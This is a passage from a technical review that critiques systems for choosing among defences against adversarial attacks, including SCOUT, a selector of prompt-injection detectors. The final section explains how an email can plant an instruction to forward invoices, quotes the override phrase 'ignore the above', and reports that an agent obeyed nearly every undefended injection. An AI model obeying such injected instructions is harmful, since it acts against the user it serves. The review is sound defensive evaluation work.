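| VNI-FGSM | 81.67 | 70.87 | −10.80 | −13% |
| AutoPGD | 65.31 | 66.00 | +0.69 | +1% |
| ZOO | 94.81 | 97.50 | +2.69 | +3% |
| CaFA | 20.85 | 32.23 | +11.38 | +55% |
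| DeepFool | 2.13 | 40.47 | +38.34 | +1,800% |

On WUSTL-IIoT, TRADES beat SAGE against five of the nine attacks, and the median relative change from TRADES to SAGE was about −9%. SAGE's average score was only 3% higher, at 61.43 compared with 59.49 for TRADES. Without DeepFool, SAGE would have been 2.6 points behind. An operator who could recognise DeepFool, use SAGE's choices against it and keep TRADES for everything else would average 63.8%, more than SAGE alone. The paper also gives a lower DeepFool score for SAGE, 36.24%, in its discussion of unseen attacks. With that figure, SAGE's average lead would fall from 1.9 points to 1.5.

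On the other three datasets, the mean relative gains were 15.2%, 5.7% and 36.5%. The abstract also reports a 3.8% gap to the oracle, but this is the gap in percentage points on Edge-IIoT, the smallest of the four gaps. The others are 8.4 points on UNSW-NB15, 11.0 on X-IIoTID and 21.9 on WUSTL-IIoT, where the gain was 201%.

Averages over attacks may understate SAGE's advantage, because a real attacker would look for the method that works best rather than use all nine equally often. Under each dataset's most damaging attack, SAGE scored 62% on UNSW-NB15, compared with 37% for the single best defence, and 32% compared with 2% on WUSTL-IIoT. On X-IIoTID the gain was about 3 points. On Edge-IIoT, where the most damaging attack was DeepFool, SAGE scored 6% and the single best defence 1.5%. Even the oracle scored only 10% there, so a better selector could not have helped much without better defences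 to choose from.

### How far the design supports these results

The main reason for doubt is that the training and test records overlap. Chen and colleagues applied every attack to the whole test part of a dataset. They used the copies at ε = 0.1 as the selector's training pool and the copies at the other strengths as its test data. As they describe the procedure, they did not split the underlying records, so each test record has nine copies in the training pool, one for each attack. The selector may do well partly by matching a record to its copies and reusing the defence that was best for them. The nearest-neighbour selector would benefit too, because the closest match for a record attacked at 0.2 is quite likely to be the same record attacked at 0.1.

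The likely size of this effect depends on how much of the pool the selector trained on, which was 50% for UNSW-NB15 and X-IIoTID, 10% for Edge-IIoT and 1% for WUSTL-IIoT. If those shares had been random samples, 99.8% of the test records on the first two datasets would have had at least one copy in training, against 61% on Edge-IIoT and 9% on WUSTL-IIoT. SAGE closed the smallest share of the gap on WUSTL-IIoT, where recognising records could help least. But four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and a larger training share did not improve the score on WUSTL-IIoT, although it would have given more test records a copy in training. Splitting the data by record would settle the question without new attacks or defences.

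Chen and colleagues tried training shares of 1%, 10%, 20% and 50% on each dataset and report the share with the highest macro F1. They also compared random forests with XGBoost by macro F1. The paper mentions no validation data apart from the training and test sets, so they may have chosen among these variants by test score. That would inflate SAGE's results by an unknown amount without inflating those of the single best defence.

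Chen and colleagues use an unusual score. They take each defence's macro F1 on the records it receives, weight it by the share of records the selector sent there, and add up the results. Suppose a selector sends 50 records to defence A, which correctly passes 49 benign records and misses one malicious record. It sends another 50 to defence B, which catches 49 malicious records and wrongly flags one benign record. The final answers are right for 98 of the 100 records and have a macro F1 of 98%. But each defence gets its only record of one class wrong, so its F1 for that class is zero and its macro F1 is 49.5%. The weighted average is therefore also 49.5%.

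It is not clear whether the researchers calculated each F1 on the assigned records, as in this example, or on the whole attacked dataset. If they used the whole dataset, a selector could never score higher than the best defence against that attack, however well it matched records to defences. The single best defence handles every record, so its score is an ordinary F1. The selector's score is not strictly comparable with it, and the difference in calculation could favour either one. Calculating F1 once, from the selector's final answers, would avoid the problem.

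An attacker who targeted the defences directly would probably do more damage than these attacks did, both to SAGE and to the fixed defences. All ten defences received the same attacked copies, so the attacks cannot have been tailored to each one. Attacks that need access to a model's internals presumably targeted the undefended network.

There were in effect only eight attacks, because the results for BIM and PGD are identical to the second decimal in every column on all four datasets. BIM, the basic iterative method, is essentially PGD without a random starting point, so the researchers probably ran PGD without one too. Counting the two as one attack slightly favours SAGE. Its share of the gap on WUSTL-IIoT rises from 8% to 12%, and the other shares rise by less than 3 points.

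SAGE's reported time of about one millisecond per record may not include running the chosen defence. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as selection time, and a single fixed defence took 2.1 to 2.4 milliseconds, so a selector that also runs one would be expected to take at least that long. If the reported time covers only the choice, a complete answer would take around 3 milliseconds. SAGE would still be much faster than running the whole portfolio, but about 8 times as fast instead of up to 29 times.

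### AMDS: different weights for different attacks

*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) describes a system that predicts the type of attack and adjusts its response accordingly. It combines the votes of six ordinary classifiers, including a decision tree, a random forest and a small neural network. All six run on every record, so the system is not strictly a selector, but it must also infer from the input which model to rely on.

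AMDS calculates three warning signals. Entropy is high when the combined prediction is uncertain. Disagreement is high when the six classifiers give different probabilities. The anomaly signal measures how far a record lies from normal benign traffic, taking into account how the columns usually vary together. After scaling each signal to between 0 and 1, AMDS adds them up:

suspicion = α · entropy + β · disagreement + γ · anomaly

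Olukola and Rahimi fitted the three weights, which sum to 1, separately for six attacks and then averaged them within two categories. The first category contains four attacks that follow or estimate the model's gradient, as FGSM and PGD do. Disagreement has the largest weight in this category, 0.45. The second category contains two attacks that change the data without using the model: injection adds random noise to every column, and morphing shifts every column by a fixed amount. Entropy has the largest weight in this category, 0.44, followed by anomaly with 0.37.

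AMDS chooses between the categories using only the anomaly signal. It classifies an attack as injection or morphing if the signal is above 0.5, and as a gradient attack otherwise. This rule put all seven attacks in the evaluation (the six plus a second version of PGD) into the right category. The task was easy, since the average anomaly signal was 0.68 to 0.85 for injection and morphing and 0.15 to 0.25 for the gradient attacks. Olukola and Rahimi warn against expecting the same accuracy with other attacks.

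The category also determines the weight of each classifier's vote, which is proportional to the cube of the classifier's accuracy against that category. A classifier with 90% accuracy therefore gets 3.4 times the weight of one with 60%, compared with 1.5 times if weight were proportional to accuracy. If the anomaly signal is close to the border, AMDS averages these weights with uniform ones. Only the most suspicious 9% of records reach this stage. AMDS classifies about three quarters of the records straight away because the classifiers are confident and agree.

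### AMDS's results

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a collection of simulated company traffic with 77 columns, AMDS had an average accuracy of 84.8% over the seven attacks. The same six classifiers with equal votes had 80.9%, and a version with adversarial training had 80.3%. The whole gain over equal voting again came from one attack, injection, against which accuracy rose from 54.5% to 83.8%. Without injection, AMDS's average would be 0.3 points below equal voting. Accuracy against morphing also rose, from 49.1% to 55.2%, but against all five gradient attacks AMDS did worse than equal voting, by 0.7 to 3.2 points. On clean data it lost 2 points.

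The comparison also lacks a counterpart to the single best defence, because Olukola and Rahimi name the best individual classifier, XGBoost, as a baseline but give no score for it in their main results. They also don't test one fixed set of voting weights fitted to all seven attacks together. Such a set might achieve much of the gain against injection without guessing the attack, since equal voting already does well against most of the gradient attacks and leaves little to lose there.

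The detection results are hard to reconcile. Olukola and Rahimi report them as AUC, the probability that a random attacked record looks more suspicious than a random clean one. The average is 0.942 when AMDS uses category weights, 0.771 with weights fitted to each attack, and 0.579 with one general set, but elsewhere in the paper the general set has an AUC of 0.971. It is also surprising that averaged weights do so much better than weights fitted to the individual attack. The paper reports an AUC of only 0.702 for the gradient weights by themselves.

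For FGSM, the AUC with category weights is 0.943, yet AMDS detected only 2.4% of the FGSM records in the robustness tests. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 10% of clean records would exceed it. If that held in the test, almost all FGSM records scored below the most suspicious tenth of clean records, and the AUC could not exceed about 0.90. The accuracy figures do not depend on AUC, so they are a safer basis for judging the system.

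### Adaptive attacks and a second dataset

Olukola and Rahimi deserve credit for testing attackers who know how AMDS works. Both adaptive attacks try to cause a wrong classification while keeping the suspicion score low. The first starts from a benign record and searches in random directions, while the second starts from a record already altered by FGSM and estimates which direction to take. AMDS kept an accuracy of 96.1% against the first attack, which succeeded 2.1% of the time, and 94.4% against the second, which succeeded 4.2% of the time.

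This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacks hardly worked on anything. Equal voting without AMDS did better under both attacks, with 97.9% and 95.8%. Neither attack lowered the suspicion score, and AMDS detected only 5.0% and 3.1% of the altered records. Ordinary PGD did far more damage in the same tests, reducing AMDS's accuracy to 80.5%. Olukola and Rahimi note that testing two attacks does not guarantee robustness. They suggest that an attacker may be unable to reduce all three signals and still cause an error, but it seems at least as likely that the search was too weak, since an attack that uses knowledge of the defence should do no worse than one that ignores it.

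On UNSW-NB15, AMDS did no better than the baseline, with 52.7% accuracy against 52.9%. Olukola and Rahimi attribute this to the number of columns, which was 190 after preprocessing, compared with 77 in the first dataset. When an attacker can change each column by up to ε, the maximum overall change grows with the square root of the number of columns, so the same ε = 0.02 makes attacks about √(190/77) ≈ 1.57 times as strong as on the first dataset. They think the attacks degraded the underlying classifiers too much for any weighting to help.

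Their own check supports this only weakly. They halved ε to 0.01, which more than cancels the factor of 1.57, and AMDS gained 0.5 points over the baseline. But the baseline's accuracy was then 51.5%, no better than under the stronger attacks, so something other than ε must have kept it low, possibly injection and morphing, whose strength does not depend on ε.

### Which kinds of novelty the tests covered

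The tests of all three systems included something new, but what was new differed between them. The entries for DYNAMITE and SAGE are based on the papers' descriptions of the procedure.

| | DYNAMITE | SAGE | AMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | No, same records at other strengths | No, same records at other strengths | Yes |
| New attack strength | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| New attack type | No | Yes, up to three withheld | Two adaptive attacks |
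| New dataset | No | No | No, repeated on a second dataset |
| New architecture | No | No | No |
| New defence | No | No | No |

SAGE suffered large losses against some of the attacks withheld in its tests, as the DeepFool example showed. Chen and colleagues had to train a separate selector for each of the four datasets because the datasets have different columns, so their results don't test transfer between datasets. They also used a single network design as the baseline. Olukola and Rahimi applied the same protocol to both of their datasets, which tests whether the method works again after fresh training, not whether weights learned on one network suit another.

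An operator with a new network would therefore have to collect labelled traffic, attack it, train all ten defences and measure them before using SAGE. By then the operator would also know which single defence had done best on that network. On WUSTL-IIoT, using that defence for every input would have scored 2 points lower on average than using SAGE.

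## Can results on earlier datasets pick a robust model for a new one?

ReLATE+ and its predecessor ReLATE, both from 2025, come closest to learning from a history of deployments. They reuse the neural-network designs that did best on the most similar past dataset. When each of six time-series datasets in turn was treated as new, ReLATE+ came within 1.6 points of the oracle's accuracy on clean data and within 3 points of its attack success rate under attack. But similarity matching may not explain these results, because ReLATE+ tries three models on the new data, and the paper does not compare this with using the same model, or the same three, on every dataset. Two studies of a related problem allow such a comparison. In one, picking by the nearest past dataset did slightly worse than a fixed choice, while in the other a learned rule did better than a fixed choice.

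### From a new dataset to three candidates

ReLATE+ chooses among 14 architectures rather than among defences. They include convolutional networks such as ResNet and InceptionTime, recurrent networks such as LSTM, and hybrids of the two. Only the choice of architecture carries over from earlier datasets. ReLATE+ retrains the chosen architecture, so a new deployment needs labelled training examples.

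Kocal and colleagues built the history by training every design on six public datasets and attacking the trained models with seven methods. These were FGSM, BIM, AutoPGD, DeepFool, MIM (which adds momentum to BIM's steps), ElasticNet (which favours changes to only a few values) and Boundary Attack (which starts from a misclassified input and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified). The performance matrix holds each model's accuracy and its attack success rate, here the percentage of inputs on which the attack changes the model's prediction. Attacks with an adjustable budget used ε = 0.1.

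When new data arrives, ReLATE+ estimates how much of it is under attack. One detector uses a Fourier transform to find changes in the overall frequency content of a series, and another uses a wavelet transform to find short local disturbances. ReLATE+ uses the larger of their two estimates. It treats the dataset as clean if that estimate is below 13%, fully attacked if it is above 87%, and partly attacked if it is in between. An XGBoost classifier then assigns the attack to one of two groups, the first containing FGSM, BIM, MIM and AutoPGD, which follow the model's gradient, and the second containing the other three attacks.

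ReLATE+ next looks for the past dataset most similar to the new one. It trains a small convolutional network on each dataset and compares datasets by the cosine of the angle between the networks' internal summaries (embeddings) of the validation data. If the new dataset is fully attacked, ReLATE+ applies every attack in the predicted group to the past datasets, finds the nearest dataset under each attack and takes a majority vote. If the new dataset is partly attacked, ReLATE+ copies its pattern of clean and attacked segments onto the past datasets before comparing them. It then tests the nearest dataset's top three designs on the new data.

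The similarity measure has a problem because each dataset has its own network, and the first unit in one network need not represent the same pattern as the first unit in another. Suppose two networks learn the same two features in opposite order, so that one represents a signal as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1). The cosine is 0, although renumbering one network's units would raise it to 1 without changing its predictions. Similar starting weights might keep the networks partly aligned, but the datasets have between 3 and 24 input channels, so the first layers cannot be identical.

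### Results with each dataset left out

The table gives averages over the six datasets. The attack figures are calculated from the differences that Kocal and colleagues report, and a lower number is better.

| | Oracle | ReLATE+ | One random model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean data, % | 95.00 | 93.45 | 81.00 | 44.38 |
| Attack success under full attack, points above the oracle | 0 | 1.9 | 18.2 | 19.7 |
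| Attack success under partial attack, points above the oracle | 0 | 2.6 | 13.7 | 18.1 |

This evaluation tests the choice of model on a held-out group, which neither DYNAMITE nor SAGE did. It covers only one kind of novelty, however, because the history already contains all seven attacks.

The chosen models came close to the oracle but were still vulnerable to attack. On UWaveGestureLibrary, a dataset of hand gestures, the full attack succeeded against the chosen model 42.9% of the time. No baseline used adversarial training, so the results don't show whether choosing a good architecture protects better than training an ordinary one to resist attacks.

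The six datasets are few and similar. The paper describes five as human activity data and the sixth, ArticularyWordRecognition, as motion data (elsewhere as speech). Transfer between fields was therefore tested only in the round where ArticularyWordRecognition was the new dataset. ReLATE+ did well there, with 99.00% clean accuracy against 99.33% for the oracle, but the dataset may be easy. On UWaveGestureLibrary, ReLATE+ fell 4.5 points short of the oracle, almost half of its total shortfall on clean data.

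Five of the seven datasets used to test ReLATE, the earlier system, reappear in ReLATE+, so the ReLATE results are not independent evidence. Kocal and colleagues tested ReLATE only on activity recognition and assumed the operator already knew whether and how the data was being attacked. ReLATE's clean accuracy was 88.5%, against 91.8% for the oracle and 76.1% for random choice, and its attack success rate averaged 4.5 points above the oracle's.

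The main reported gap to the oracle shrank from 4.2% in ReLATE to 2.02% in ReLATE+, but ReLATE+ also dropped two datasets and two attacks and added one dataset. The oracle's clean accuracy rose by 3.2 points with the same 14 designs, so the second set of datasets was probably easier.

### Three tries against one

ReLATE+ keeps the best of three candidates, while the random baseline picks one model at random. When the 14 models are ranked from best to worst, a single random pick has an expected rank of 7.5, and the best of three random picks has an expected rank of 15/4 = 3.75. ReLATE+ would therefore beat this baseline even if its similarity scores were random.

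The published averages limit what the best of three random picks could have scored on clean data. If about ten models reach 95% on a typical dataset and the other four are near 44%, three picks would almost always include a good one, and the best of them would average about 94.5%. If instead one model reaches 95%, one is at 44% and the other twelve are at 83%, the best of three would average about 85.5%. Both cases fit the averages in the table, so ReLATE+'s 93.45% could be about 8 points better than the best of three random picks or about 1 point worse.

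The same calculation favours ReLATE+ under attack if "worst model" means the worst on each dataset, as it does for clean data. Three random picks would then have an attack success rate 7 to 11 points above the oracle's under partial attack and about 15 points above it under full attack, far worse than ReLATE+. But the full-attack figures would also imply that, on a typical dataset, one model resists attack and the other 13 are almost equally vulnerable, which would be strange for such varied designs. "Worst model" may instead mean the one with the highest average attack success rate over all datasets, in which case the published figures are not enough to tell whether ReLATE+ does better than three random picks.

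The compute saving has a similar explanation. Kocal and colleagues report that ReLATE+ needs 77.68% less computation than the oracle, which trains and attacks all 14 models (though their figures for the three cases, 81%, 73% and 76%, average 76.67%). Training 3 models instead of 14 saves about 79%, so three random picks would save roughly as much without any detector or similarity measure. Training one fixed model would save 93%. None of these figures include the computation needed to fill the performance matrix.

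### Picking by test score

ReLATE+ appears to choose among its three candidates by their scores on the new dataset's test data, and the reported result is the winner's score on that same data. Some of the winner's lead will be luck, especially on small test sets. BasicMotions, for example, has 40 test series, so classifying one more correctly raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Choosing by test score doesn't inflate the random baseline's result, but it inflates the oracle's more than ReLATE+'s because the oracle takes the highest of 14 test scores.

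An operator would have to choose among the three candidates using validation data, which is scarce. Kocal and colleagues reserve 20% of the training data for validation, which leaves 6 series in ERing, 8 in BasicMotions and at most 55 in any dataset. With six series, three decent models would often tie, and ReLATE+ would then keep much of its advantage only if all three were good. Reporting the average score of the three, along with the score of the one that validation data would have picked, would show how much of the result depends on using the test data to choose.

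### Would one fixed model do as well?

The most important missing comparison is with the single best model. Reusing the winners from an earlier dataset works only if rankings carry over between datasets, and the more they carry over, the better a fixed choice does too. Matching by similarity helps only if similar datasets agree on the ranking more than dissimilar ones do. Kocal and colleagues could check this with the results they already have, by testing the three designs with the best average over the five past datasets in the same way. They could also test the top three from a randomly chosen past dataset. If either set did as well as ReLATE+, the similarity measure would add nothing.

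Results for other classifiers suggest that choosing a model for each dataset may gain little on clean data. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026) reports the accuracy of eight leading methods on four of the six datasets (BasicMotions, Cricket, ERing and ArticularyWordRecognition). One of them, HC2, had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on all four, averaging 99.6%, so even a perfect selector among the eight could not have beaten it. All eight scored 100% on BasicMotions, which the archive's curators leave out of their recommended subset partly because it is trivial for most algorithms. None of the eight is among ReLATE+'s 14 designs. The comparison also involved no attacks, and the best design may vary much more under attack.

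The comparison of similarity measures does not fill the gap. Kocal and colleagues compared their embeddings with dynamic time warping, which stretches two series in time to align them, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution must move to become another. The embeddings came closest to the oracle on average, though not in every case, and took about 18% less time. But the researchers chose the measure by its results on the same six datasets, and the comparison included no option that ignored similarity.

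The tests with different attack strengths also raise doubts about how much the earlier steps matter. At ε = 0.1, 40 of the 42 combinations of dataset and attack were correctly labelled as fully attacked, and the attack grouping was right 89% of the time. However, the 13% threshold was tuned on these same datasets, two of which had false-alarm rates of 12.2%. For the gradient attacks, lowering ε to 0.01 reduced the average share of attacked data that the wavelet detector flagged from over 90% to about 44%, and the share that the Fourier detector flagged from about 83% to 57%. At those rates, ReLATE+ would mistake a typical fully attacked dataset for a partly attacked one. Yet model selection got only 0.42% worse under weak attacks, which the paper lists as ε = 0.001 for this test, and 0.35% better at ε = 0.2. Either the choice of model hardly depends on what the detectors find, or the selection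 test did not include their errors.

### The nearest past dataset against a fixed choice

Among the studies found, no other work uses earlier results to choose a defence or a robust model for an unseen dataset under attack. Two studies do something similar for *distribution shift*, where the data a model is used on differs from its training data, but not because of an attacker. A common cause of failure is a spurious correlation. For example, if most of the cows in the training photos stand on grass, a classifier may learn to recognise grass and then fail on cows at the beach. Many training methods address this problem, and the best one varies by dataset. The two studies cannot show how well selection would work against an attacker who adapts, but they test the same basic idea and include a baseline that ReLATE+ lacks.

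Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared 22 methods and found that the best one on a dataset of birds was the second worst on another image collection. They propose choosing the method that did best on the most similar benchmark, where similarity depends on a single number:

*K* = log [*P*(worst group | reweighted model) / *P*(worst group | ordinary model)]

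Both models are the same network, but the reweighted one gives more weight to examples from small groups, such as cows at the beach. Each *P* is the probability that a model assigns to the correct labels in the worst-performing test group. A high *K* means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty.

Bell and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, leaving out each in turn when looking for the closest benchmark. They compared the closest-benchmark rule with always using ReSample, the method with the best average over the benchmarks they considered valid. The rule did better on five datasets, tied on one and did worse on two, which they count in favour of similarity. However, worst-group accuracy averaged 71.8% with the rule and 72.3% with ReSample. Four of the rule's five wins were by about 1 point or less, while it lost by 7.7 points on MetaShift, a dataset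 of cats and dogs.

Two of the wins also came from datasets that are near-copies of each other. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by putting new backgrounds into Waterbirds, and each was the other's closest match. But ReSample also had a small advantage, because its average included the datasets used for testing.

### Learning a rule from hundreds of datasets

A larger training history gave better results. Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, trained a selector to choose among five training methods: ordinary training; oversampling, which repeats examples from small groups; undersampling, which discards examples from large ones; GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest error; and logits adjustment, which requires a wider safety margin for small groups.

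To build the history, they resampled CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, into 720 artificial datasets with different sizes and imbalances. In one family of tasks, the classifier must tell whether a mouth is slightly open, and lipstick is the misleading cue. The selector's meta-features are dataset size, number of input dimensions, the strength of three kinds of imbalance and a measure of how easily a model can pick up the misleading cue. Its labels mark every method whose error is within 5 points of the best, so narrow wins count for less than wide ones.

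Jiang and Teney trained the selector on 80% of the CelebA tasks and tested it on the rest and on 129 tasks built from MetaShift. The table shows the error on the worst group, in per cent. The fixed method is the one that did best on the CelebA test tasks, which was undersampling for ResNet18 and logits adjustment for CLIP. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Test tasks | Network | Oracle | Selector | Fixed method | Random choice | Gap closed |
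|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet18 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 49.8 | 53.4 | 43% |
| CelebA | CLIP | 36.3 | 39.1 | 41.4 | 45.4 | 45% |
| MetaShift | ResNet18 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 40.1 | 43.1 | 30% |
| MetaShift | CLIP | 24.5 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 23% |

The selector beat the fixed method on a dataset that was absent from its history, but by only about 1 point. Jiang and Teney's baseline for the single best method is easier to beat. It scored 42.4% and 31.7% on MetaShift, and against it the selector would close about 60% of the gap. But a fixed choice should have the same scores as one of the five methods, and these match none of them, so the table is the safer comparison. In a similar experiment with text, a selector trained on online comments was tested on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Its error was 58.3%, compared with 63.6% for the same baseline and 55.9% for the oracle.

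A nearest-neighbour selector gained almost nothing from the same history. Its errors on the CelebA tasks were 49.3% and 41.5%, compared with 49.8% and 41.4% for the fixed methods. This is discouraging for ReLATE+, which also relies on the nearest match but has only five past datasets, whereas Jiang and Teney had 576.

A simple decision tree did nearly as well as the neural network, and its rules make sense. It selects undersampling when the imbalance is severe and the dataset is large enough to spare some examples, logits adjustment when the imbalance is large but examples are scarce, and ordinary training or oversampling when the imbalance is mild. There is reason to expect these rules to carry over to new data, because the meta-features measure the problem the methods are meant to fix. Measuring the imbalance exactly requires labels for the misleading cue, but the selector still worked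 with estimates. None of the studies found identifies comparable meta-features that predict which adversarial defence will work best on a new dataset.

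## Do selectors of prompt-injection detectors work on new benchmarks and with new detectors?

On its own benchmark, SCOUT missed 16 of 255 attacks, while a GPT-4o judge that read every request missed 30. But SCOUT blocked 14 of 195 harmless requests, and the judge blocked 4. On two outside benchmarks, SCOUT was about as accurate as the judge and faster. On a third, it was 8 to 9 points more accurate, but several of its detectors had been trained on data from that source. New detectors can be added to SCOUT without retraining it, but the two that Zhang and colleagues added made it miss more attacks. Related routers choose among guard models, which screen prompts and answers for harmful content. Some of these routers kept part of their advantage on unseen data, but a simple nearest-neighbour router lost most of its ability to find unsafe content.

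### Prompt injection and the ways to detect it

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. If someone asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, one email might contain an instruction to forward all invoices to another address. A detector checks the material first and blocks it if it appears to contain such an instruction. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) measures both how often a detector misses attacks and how often it blocks harmless inputs. Harmless inputs are often blocked because much legitimate text contains instructions, such as an email with a request to call back.

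Detectors use different evidence. Keyword rules flag phrases like "ignore the above" in less than a millisecond. Slightly slower classifiers use either an embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises the text's meaning, or the full text, as DeBERTa does. Other detectors monitor a language model while it processes the input. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes one of these, Attention Tracker, which uses attention heads, the components that set how much each word influences the processing of the others. Attention Tracker first finds the heads that lose focus on the trusted instruction when an injection is present, then scores each new input as one minus those heads' average focus on that instruction. PIShield fits a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The slowest option is a judge, a large language model prompted to give a verdict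 on each request.

The best detector depends on the test. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that transformer classifiers did best on familiar data and on the main set of unfamiliar data, but a simple word-based classifier was unexpectedly competitive on a benchmark of hard cases.

### How SCOUT chooses

SCOUT's standard portfolio has seven light detectors and a GPT-4o judge. The light detectors are keyword rules, three embedding classifiers, DeBERTa, Attention Tracker and AlignSentinel, which also uses a model's attention patterns. Zhang and colleagues ran each detector once on 400 labelled "anchor" inputs and recorded its verdict and its time. These records form a small performance matrix. SCOUT then handles each new request as follows:

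1. An embedding model retrieves the ten most similar anchors. Its instructions are to match the type of attack, the hiding method and the format (email, code, web page) and to ignore the topic.
2. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, receives the request, a description of one detector and that detector's results on the five nearest anchors. It writes a short explanation and predicts whether the detector will be right and how long it will take. It does this for every detector.
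3. SCOUT runs the light detectors that the predictor expects to be right. If there are none, the request goes straight to the judge.
4. These detectors vote. The weight of each vote is 0.6 times the detector's accuracy on the ten retrieved anchors plus 0.4 times its accuracy on all 400.
5. If one answer has at least 87.5% of the total weight, it is final. Otherwise the judge decides, unless the predictor expects the judge to be wrong, in which case the vote stands.

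For example, a detector that was right on nine of the ten retrieved anchors and on 70% of all anchors has a weight of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. Suppose this detector and another with a weight of 0.62 vote "attack", while a third with a weight of 0.50 votes "benign". The attack verdict then has 1.44 / 1.94 = 74% of the weight, so the judge decides. Even with seven detectors of equal weight, a single dissenting vote leaves the majority with only 86%. At this threshold, SCOUT therefore comes close to accepting the light detectors' answer if all those it selected agree, and using the judge if they don't.

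Zhang and colleagues trained the predictor on 29,551 examples in two stages. It first learned to imitate explanations written by a larger model that could see the outcome. Reinforcement learning then gave it no reward for a wrong prediction of correctness and 1 to 2 points for a right one, depending on the accuracy of its time estimate.

### Results on SCOUT's own benchmark

SCOUT-450 contains 255 attacks and 195 benign requests. Zhang and colleagues included many attacks hidden in long web pages, emails, code and tool outputs because single detectors are weakest on these. The next table shows their published rates converted to counts.

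| Method | Missed attacks (of 255) | False alarms (of 195) | Accuracy, % | Time, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge on every request | 30 | 4 | 92.4 | 656 |
| SCOUT | 16 | 14 | 93.3 | 395 |
| Same pool, no predictor | 23 | 13 | 92.0 | 463 |
| Same pool, equal vote weights | 20 | 13 | 92.7 | 516 |
| SCOUT with a nearest-neighbour predictor | 28 | 13 | 90.9 | 412 |
| SCOUT with a small neural network as predictor | 22 | 24 | 89.8 | 339 |
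| SCOUT with Qwen3-4B before training | 28 | 14 | 90.7 | 388 |
| Majority vote of the light detectors | 64 | 55 | 73.6 | 26 |

SCOUT made only four more correct decisions than the judge, which could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that it missed fewer attacks and raised more false alarms. SCOUT sent 256 requests to the judge and settled the other 194 with light detectors. Assuming that the judge gave the same verdicts in both runs, the light detectors caught at least 14 attacks that the judge would have missed and missed at most two that it would have caught. They also added at least ten false alarms and removed at most three. Splits this uneven would rarely happen by chance.

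The size of the improvement is less certain. Zhang and colleagues chose the 87.5% threshold and the 0.6 weight by comparing results on these same 450 requests, which probably overstates SCOUT's performance. The small "tool" category also accounts for 8 of the 14 fewer missed attacks, and DeBERTa alone would have been enough there. Without the "hidden" category, SCOUT would still miss fewer attacks than the judge but would be slightly less accurate (94.7% compared with 95.4%).

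Zhang and colleagues do not report results for an oracle, but their results by category allow an estimate. Attention Tracker caught every hidden attack, DeBERTa caught every tool attack, and the judge missed one of the remaining attacks and blocked four benign requests. The oracle would therefore make at most five errors, and at least one, because there was at least one request on which every detector in the pool was wrong. If the judge is taken as the single best defence, SCOUT closed 12% to 14% of the accuracy gap between the judge and the oracle. A selector may be unable to close much of the rest, because the oracle gets credit for the attacks caught by Attention Tracker, which also flagged 96% of ordinary benign requests.

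Whether stopping more attacks justifies blocking more harmless requests depends on how common attacks are. They make up 57% of SCOUT-450. If 1 request in 100 were an attack, SCOUT would stop five or six more attacks than the judge in every 10,000 requests and block about 500 more harmless ones. That second difference could be even larger in ordinary traffic, because among the 90 benign requests with no instructions beyond the user's own goal, SCOUT blocked ten and the judge blocked one.

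In a follow-up test, Zhang and colleagues passed the 16 missed attacks to an agent based on Qwen3-4B with simulated tools, and it carried out the injected action every time. Without any defence, it did so for 252 of the 255 attacks. A more capable agent might resist more of them.

The 40% saving in time comes from the requests that never reach the judge. The total includes 25 milliseconds per request for the predictor, which is its share of processor time when many prompts run together. A single request would wait longer, because the predictor generates about 110 tokens (word fragments) one after another, which probably takes a few tenths of a second with a model of this size. The delay a user notices is therefore likely to fall by less than 40%.

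### How much the predictor contributes

A pool of detectors with a judge does fairly well without a learned predictor. When all light detectors voted and the judge settled disagreements, the system missed 23 attacks, seven fewer than the judge alone. Adding the predictor cut missed attacks from 23 to 16 and time by 15%, but added one false alarm. Giving all votes equal weight instead of learned weights raised missed attacks from 16 to 20. Because these differences are four to seven attacks and the threshold was tuned for SCOUT, this is only moderate evidence that the predictor and the learned weights help.

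Four weaker predictors gave lower accuracy than the pool without a predictor. One was a nearest-neighbour predictor, which checked whether a detector had been right on most of the ten nearest anchors. Another was a small neural network that used the embedding and the detector's identity. These two did worse even though Zhang and colleagues gave each its own best threshold. The other two were the untrained Qwen3-4B and the version that had completed only the first stage of training.

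This is probably because a detector's failures are hard to predict. SCOUT's predictor was right about the light detectors 73.9% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the nearest-neighbour method and 62.6% for the small network. Always predicting "correct" would have been right about 65% of the time on the five light detectors for which Zhang and colleagues list accuracies. For the judge, SCOUT's predictor was right 92.7% of the time, but always predicting "correct" would have scored 92.4%, so the predictor gave almost no useful information about when GPT-4o would fail.

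Predicting whether a detector will be right is also easier for a model that can detect attacks itself. If the predictor recognises an attack, it can predict that an oversensitive detector will be correct. Zhang and colleagues tested the predictor as a detector, without anchors or votes. It had 92.7% accuracy on SCOUT-450, but caught only 25% to 46% of attacks on the outside benchmarks. Some of SCOUT's success on its own benchmark may therefore come from the predictor's ability to detect attacks, which did not carry over.

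Zhang and colleagues also tested an even simpler system, another copy of Qwen3-4B trained directly on the attack and benign labels of the 2,700 inputs behind the predictor's training examples. On SCOUT-450, it missed six attacks and raised six false alarms, less than half of SCOUT's total errors, but on the outside benchmarks it missed 53% to 75% of attacks. SCOUT-450 therefore mainly tests new inputs from a familiar distribution, where a good filter can make a selector unnecessary, so any advantage for SCOUT has to come from unfamiliar data.

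### Adding detectors and changing the judge

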